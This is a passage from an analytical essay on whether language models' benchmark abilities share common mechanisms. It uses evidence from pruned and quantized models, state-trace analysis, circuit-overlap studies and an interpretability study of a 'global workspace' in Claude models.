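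This could explain why GSM8K scores fall faster than MMLU scores, since a model has to write several correct steps in a row to solve a GSM8K problem. It could also explain why Liu and colleagues found larger losses on harder math problems. When they stored the weights and all the intermediate numbers of the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, it lost 4.2 points on competition problems (AIME), 1.4 on the easier MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K. But there were only 120 AIME problems, so the loss amounts to five answers. The same 4-bit model also lost nothing on LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which the original model had scored lower than on AIME, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the losses.

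Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* that reasoning is the ability most sensitive to numerical precision, while memorization depends more on the sample text used for quantization. If these two settings affect abilities in different proportions, a single shared resource is a poor explanation. Reasoning's sensitivity to precision wouldn't be enough to rule out that explanation, because reasoning tasks are usually longer and harder than memory tasks.

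Some low scores after pruning may not reflect a loss of reasoning ability. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that pruned reasoning models often get stuck repeating themselves and never commit to an answer, which a mathematics benchmark would count as a mistake. With 50 to 60 percent of their weights removed, the models still recognized when to stop if researchers gave them a correct chain of reasoning to read.

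### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis can separate differences in difficulty from differences in what the abilities depend on. The psychologist Donald Bamber introduced the method, and John Dunn and Kim Kirsner applied similar reasoning to dissociations. The researcher plots scores on one task against scores on another, with one point for each condition. If both scores depend on a single resource and never fall as it increases, all the points lie on one curve that never turns downward. The curve can otherwise have any shape, so it doesn't matter if one task is harder or starts to fail earlier.

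The invented scores below are for five copies of one model. They show two possible results for factual recall alongside the same mathematics scores.

| Copy | Mathematics | Recall, one resource | Recall, two resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Lightly pruned | 76 | 60 | 60 |
| Lightly quantized | 72 | 54 | 68 |
| Heavily pruned | 64 | 44 | 44 |
| Heavily quantized | 50 | 30 | 62 |

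With one resource, the copies rank in the same order on mathematics and recall. With two resources, the lightly pruned copy scores higher than the lightly quantized one on mathematics (76 to 72) but lower on recall (60 to 68), so no rising curve can pass through both points. The pruned copies and the quantized copies would each lie on a rising curve of their own, so the researcher can discover the second resource only by comparing the two kinds of damage.

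A reversal like this follows the same logic as a double dissociation between damaged copies, but neither copy has to keep either ability intact. Ordinary dissociations are less reliable. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many dissociations that psychologists had used as evidence for separate processes disappear under state-trace analysis, because they relied on the assumption that scores change linearly with the resource.

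State-trace analysis is also useful for networks because it uses only the order of the scores, and the size of a drop is a poor measure of the damage. Gupta and colleagues quantized ten attention heads that Pythia-410M, a small model, uses to retrieve a name from its prompt. The heads' direct contribution to the correct answer fell by 1.70 units, but the model's overall preference for that answer fell by only 0.54 because other parts of the model compensated. In a separate comparison, they disabled enough heads to remove 0.5 units. The smallest model made up the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion parameters, still lost 0.38. Ratios between drops can therefore partly reflect compensation.

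The Llama copies in von Rad and colleagues' comparison look much like the one-resource result. Their MMLU and GSM8K scores fall together, except for differences of less than two points among the quantized copies, which chance could explain. Global-MMLU gives one possible reversal, since the GPTQ copy scores higher than the SmoothQuant copy on the English test (61.4 to 58.8) but lower on the multilingual one (49.3 to 51.5). The multilingual gap is about 2.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence when seven copies give 21 pairs to compare.

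Minitron-Depth, a version of the same model, clearly does not fit the pattern. Its developers removed half of the layers and then retrained it. It scored 60.9 on MMLU, well above the SparseGPT copy's 48.3, but only 30.0 on GSM8K, below that copy's 36.9. This is weak evidence about the original network, because the retraining may have restored or taught some abilities more than others.

Cheng and colleagues provide a reversal without retraining. These are the increases in error, in nats, for two copies of Gemma 4 31B:

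| Damage | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights removed | 0.68 | 0.77 | 2.89 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.28 |

The pruned copy is better at mathematics but worse at the other two abilities, so the copies can't differ only in how much of one resource they have left. In five of the 14 models, one copy is better at mathematics and the other at question answering, although the differences are sometimes tiny. Cheng and colleagues used only 64 examples per ability, which weakens this evidence because a reversal requires both differences to be real. The 0.26-nat gap in mathematics is much less secure than the 1.61-nat gap in question answering.

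A reversal can also mean that a score is a bad measure of the ability. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* stresses that researchers assume in advance that scores rise with the latent variable, and a curve that turns downward could mean that this assumption is wrong. That may have happened in Qwen3 4B, whose error on question answering fell by 1.76 nats when Cheng and colleagues removed 40 percent of its weights. It would be surprising if pruning had made the model that much better at answering questions. Four pruned copies of another model, OLMo 3 32B, also had lower error than the original but did not get more answers exactly right.

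Test formats can also produce reversals. If pruning causes endless loops and quantization doesn't, a pruned copy could do worse than a quantized one on written mathematics but better on multiple-choice law, even if the two subjects share every mechanism except the one for finishing an answer. Both tests should therefore use the same format.

### Damaged copies as a population

With enough compressed copies of one model, a researcher could run a factor analysis on their scores, which would almost certainly produce a large general factor. Across the seven compressed copies of Llama 3.1 8B in the table above, MMLU and GSM8K scores correlate at 0.98, higher than most of the correlations found across different models.

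This correlation is weak evidence about whether knowledge and arithmetic share a mechanism, because some copies are much more damaged than others. The amount of damage affects both skills, just as scale does across models, so it would produce a general factor even if the skills were completely separate.

State-trace analysis has the same limitation if the copies differ only in how much they are damaged. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of how people recognize faces, explains that several latent variables produce a single rising curve when one underlying variable controls them all. Testing more levels of pruning would only add points to the same curve.

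### Matching different kinds of damage

To avoid this problem, a researcher could compare different kinds of damage that do equal harm overall. They would prune one copy of the model in small steps, quantize another, measure each version's prediction error on a large sample of ordinary text, and select a pruned and a quantized version with the same error. If overall error depends on a single resource, and always rises as that resource shrinks, the two versions have the same amount left. Their scores should then match in mathematics, in law and on every other test that depends only on that resource. A large difference in the mix of scores would be evidence against a single resource, and the difficulty of the tests couldn't explain it.

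Matching the copies by the percentage of weights removed would not work, because the same percentage can do very different amounts of damage. Cheng and colleagues found that removing 70 percent of Gemma 3 4B's weights raised its error on mathematics by 20.6 nats when they removed the smallest weights, but by only 2.1 nats when they used Wanda. As with ablation, the damage also has to be mild, and the copies need to be tested without retraining.

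None of these compression studies matched copies in this way. A researcher who does should compare the scores directly instead of running another factor analysis, because holding overall error fixed would push the correlations toward negative values. Removing the general factor had a similar effect in Krakauer's analysis.

Equal scores would be harder to interpret than unequal ones, because pruning and rounding might happen to damage two separate mechanisms in the same proportions. That coincidence becomes less likely with each added kind of damage, especially if the methods are as different as deleting layers, rounding weights and adding random noise.

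## Whether different tasks use the same internal circuits

Damaging a model shows which abilities fail together, but abilities that rely on separate mechanisms can also fail together. Researchers can instead trace which parts of an intact model contribute to each task, and check whether mathematics, law and recall use the same parts. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task.

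### How researchers find a circuit

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block of neurons. Every head and block adds its output to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token, which later heads and blocks take as input. A circuit can consist of whole heads and blocks, single neurons, or the connections between parts.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a second network to represent a model's activity as features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept, such as Texas.

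The basic method for finding a circuit is activation patching, which needs two prompts with different answers. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The key on the cabinet" it should prefer "is". The researcher runs the first prompt but replaces one attention head's output with that head's output on the second. Suppose the preference for "are" is 4 units on the first prompt and −4 on the second. If replacing one head lowers the preference from 4 to 2, that head accounts for a quarter of the 8-unit difference. A head whose replacement lowers it only to 3.9 has little effect.

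This takes a separate run for every part, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using the formula that underlies Han and colleagues' importance scores. The researcher then keeps the top-scoring parts, often 1 to 10 percent.

To check the result, researchers can leave the circuit alone and give everything outside it the values from the second prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

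(preference with the circuit − preference on prompt 2) / (preference on prompt 1 − preference on prompt 2)

If the preference is still 3 in the example, the faithfulness is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.875. Researchers can also run this test on a different task from the one the circuit came from, to see whether the circuit is useful there.

### What overlap should be compared with

Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 neurons with 20 in common have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. If each circuit contains a fraction *q* of all the parts, the overlap expected by chance is about *q*/(2 − *q*). That is 0.005 for circuits with 1 percent of the parts and 0.053 for circuits with 10 percent.

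Circuits for two tasks can overlap more than chance simply because some parts of a model matter for almost any text. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did. In one Llama model, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. An overlap of 0.56 between addition and science questions would therefore be no reason to think that they share a reasoning process.

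Single neurons gave very different results. Circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, and disabling a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more harm than disabling another task's. But low overlap can also mislead, because two tasks can't be expected to share more neurons than two samples of one task. In a typical case, only about 4 percent of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples.

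Even variants of the same task have fairly different circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the connections in these circuits overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66 on average, and some variants' circuits did not work well on other variants. The circuit found also depends on the tracing method. Li and Subramani used two methods, and their whole-component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than one method's circuits for different tasks. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without two others from the same study, one for unrelated tasks and one for two samples of the same task.

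### Circuits that related tasks share

An early study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), found that two seemingly unrelated tasks share many circuit components in GPT-2 Medium, which was small even for 2023. In one task, the model is given text about Matthew and Robert and must predict that Robert gave the ring to Matthew. In the other, it is given a list of colored objects and must name the color of one.

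In the name task, some of GPT-2's heads detect that "Robert" appears twice, others mark it as a name to ignore, and "mover" heads then copy the remaining name into the answer. In the color task, the model also detects a repeated word and copies an answer with mover heads, but the heads in between point to the right color instead of ruling out a wrong name. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads.

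Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't distinguish a shared procedure from parts that every task needs. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick have two partial answers. In a smaller GPT-2, a known circuit for comparing numbers shared essentially no heads with the name circuit. They also adjusted four heads to make the color circuit work like the name circuit, which raised accuracy on the color task from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. Parts that every task needs would not explain why knowing the name circuit let them repair the color circuit.

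The best-controlled evidence concerns grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1 percent of units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. Agreement includes matching a verb to its subject ("the dogs bark") and a determiner to its noun ("these dogs").

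| Sets of units compared | Average share in common |
|---|---|
| Same phenomenon, different sentences | 63–95% |
| Two phenomena within one type of agreement | 23–69% |
| Phenomena from different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| An agreement phenomenon and an unrelated one | 6–8% |
| Correct sentences with random labels | 1% |

Different types of agreement share more units than unrelated phenomena do, but far fewer than two samples of the same phenomenon. No unit was in the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena, and the most widely shared unit was in the top 1 percent for 52. Disabling a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. In the DeepSeek model, the average loss was only 0.8 points, so the selected units may not matter much in that model.

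Features show a few cases in more detail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to describe the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The step from state to capital therefore works for more than one state, as we would expect of a reusable procedure.

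Lindsey and colleagues describe the model's computations as abstract and general across very different contexts. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison summarizes their finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. But Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. Their examples therefore show that models can reuse a circuit, but they don't show how often this happens.

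Tasks that sound similar can share many components or very few. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that any two text-judging tasks shared about half or more of their components in Gemma 3 12B. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that six instruction-following tasks shared very few of their most important heads or neurons in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The judging tasks may have more in common, and the studies' different tracing methods could also explain some of the difference.

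### Where the sharing stops

Language and arithmetic mostly use different connections, even when the words are the same. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The circuit a model used depended more on the task than on the symbols it read. Calculating 2 × 1 + 3 used similar circuits whether the problem was in digits or in words. Spelling out the same expression without calculating it used a different circuit.

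Kisako and colleagues also looked for a shared ability to handle nested structure. One task asked which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first, and another asked for the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. If models had a general procedure for nesting, both tasks should have used it. But the two tasks used largely separate circuits, and neither circuit contributed much to the other task.

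Models may not use a single procedure even for arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that models often rely on a collection of heuristics rather than a robust method. For example, one heuristic might favor answers between 150 and 180 when the inputs are about the right size. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that symbolic sums, computer code and word problems share a compact core of neurons that implement such heuristics. The overlap peaked at a moderate circuit size, then fell as the analysis added less important neurons. If the formats shared a large pool of general-purpose neurons, the overlap should have kept rising. The heuristics are shared across formats of arithmetic, but one about the size of a sum would not help a model answer a law question.

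Circuits are also far from fully shared between formats. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in written-out English, Spanish and Italian. The 1 percent of neurons most important for digits had an overlap of 0.145 with those for English, 0.078 with those for Spanish and 0.069 with those for Italian. Even the lowest figure is about 14 times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the important neurons differ between formats. Kisako and colleagues probably found closer agreement between digits and words partly because they traced connections between larger parts of the model.

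A clustering program grouped Han and colleagues' 46 tasks based only on how much the tasks' neurons overlapped, and its groups largely matched the researchers' four subject domains. The match scored 0.78 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives about 0. The reasoning domains used different neurons in the same middle and late layers, so finding two abilities in the same layer is very weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

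Mixture-of-experts models have separate modules by design. A layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This division doesn't show that abilities are separate, because the router could sort tokens by grammar or spelling and send tokens from every subject to the same experts. Researchers would have to compare the experts each task uses, with the same controls as for other circuits.

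The neuron-level results fit a model with families of related skills better than one with a single mechanism for everything. However, patching has the same limitation as Han and colleagues' importance scores, since it would miss a general process that runs identically on both prompts.

### A workspace that many tasks use

The strongest candidate for a general mechanism comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports that Claude models keep a small set of concepts in a form that many later processes can use. The term "global workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which proposes that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialized processes at once.

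They looked for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. If *h*(ℓ,*t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, a small change to it alters the final layer at that token and every later token *t*′. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final,*t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ,*t*)

Combining *J*(ℓ) with the model's last step, which turns numbers into a score for each vocabulary token, gives one direction per token. Moving the residual stream in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

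Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time. The J-space is the set of states formed by adding together a small number of them in non-negative amounts. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activity, and useful content appears in it only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

Researchers can test whether the model uses this content by swapping one direction for another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" is active in the J-space although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer on 70 percent of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

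To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers also located each intermediate concept by a different method and split its representation into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer on 61 percent of trials. Swapping the outside part, which carried most of the variance, changed it on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

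Several operations can use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Perhaps the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or perhaps the measured directions don't match how it represents them.

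Other tasks do not use the J-space. When Sonnet processed a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The researchers then removed the ten most active directions at each token across a range of layers, except directions for words the model was about to say. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

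| Effect of the heaviest removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | MMLU, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out |
| Large | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets, trivia without options |

The arithmetic problems in GSM8K fell in between. The model did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, probably because the written steps replaced the missing workspace.

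A mechanism that supports translation, ciphers and sonnets is general, but it doesn't match the general factor well. MMLU tests had some of the highest loadings on that factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, so if the workspace were the single cause of all the scores, damaging it should have lowered the MMLU score sharply. The damaged Sonnet also doesn't look like a naturally weaker model, because it scored well below Haiku 4.5 on the badly affected tasks but stayed close to the intact Sonnet on MMLU.

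Multiple-choice questions may need less of the workspace than harder benchmarks do. The method also captures only concepts that correspond to a single token, so some of the workspace may have survived. Testing on newer, harder benchmarks would help settle both points. If they hold, the workspace could be one important cause among several, but MMLU would still need another explanation.

### From shared circuits to the general factor

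A circuit that every task uses can explain the general factor only if it works better in some models than in others and those differences predict factor scores among models of equal scale. None of the circuit studies above tests this.

Swaps worked less often in Haiku than in the larger Claude models, so the quality of the workspace could differ between models. But three models from one developer are too few to settle this, and size could explain the gap. Swaps may also have failed more often because the researchers' tool fits Haiku badly, rather than because Haiku's workspace is worse.

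A proper study could use the mechanism that combines two facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers would take about 100 open models and test each one only on facts it can already state separately, so that a missing fact isn't mistaken for a weak mechanism. For each model, they would measure how strongly the intermediate step (Texas) is represented internally and how reliably replacing it with another state changes the answer. Accuracy on the two-step questions wouldn't be enough, because it is another benchmark score and doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

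They would then compute factor scores from benchmarks that contain no such questions, and correlate them with the quality of the mechanism while holding training compute and data fixed. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 in four out of five attempts takes about 86 models. The researchers should also measure a circuit with a narrow job, such as subject–verb agreement. If the narrow circuit's quality predicted the factor scores equally well, both measures would probably reflect how well the developers trained the model.

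The quality of the mechanism should also account for the correlations between benchmarks. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the benchmarks would correlate at roughly 0.64 on average among models with equal parameter counts. To explain all of that correlation, the mechanism's quality would have to correlate at √0.64, or 0.8, with each benchmark among models of equal size. If it correlated at only 0.5, holding it fixed would lower the average correlation to (0.64 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.52, and most of the general factor would remain.

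The last step is to weaken or improve the mechanism. Weakening it in a strong model should lower each test's score in proportion to the test's loading. Improving it would give stronger evidence, because damage to almost any shared part lowers many scores, while few changes raise them. The repair of GPT-2's color circuit shows that such an improvement is possible for one task. For a general mechanism, a single repair would have to raise scores in mathematics, law and recall.

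The study by de Varda and colleagues comes closest to this design. Across their 13 models, those with more overlap between the neurons they used for digits and those they used for English words were better at sums written in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but the Italian result was not statistically significant.

The researchers report no adjustment for model size, although the models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. If overlap and accuracy each correlated at 0.7 with log size, the partial correlation for English would be 0.51, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.84. Low overlap could also be a result of low accuracy. The researchers traced each circuit from the model's own answers, right or wrong, and in a separate check on one Llama model, a digit circuit traced from wrong answers was almost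 useless for predicting success in other formats. A model that gets most Italian sums wrong may therefore produce a muddled Italian circuit that overlaps little with its other circuits.

Overlap alone also doesn't show how well a mechanism works. Li and Subramani traced circuits at several points in the training of a small model, OLMo 2 1B. Circuits for different examples of the same task shared the most components very early in training, and shared fewer as training continued.

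De Varda and colleagues' results for individual problems are stronger because they compare problems within each model, which holds model size fixed. In 12 of the 13 models, English sums that made more use of the digit neurons were significantly more likely to be correct. As a causal test, the researchers swapped the plus and minus signs in each problem but gave the digit neurons their values from the original problem. The more this shifted the model back toward its original answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. The relationship was much weaker for random neurons. A circuit's involvement thus predicts success within a single model, at least across different ways of writing a sum. The same method could test whether use of a circuit traced on mathematics also predicts which law questions a model gets right.
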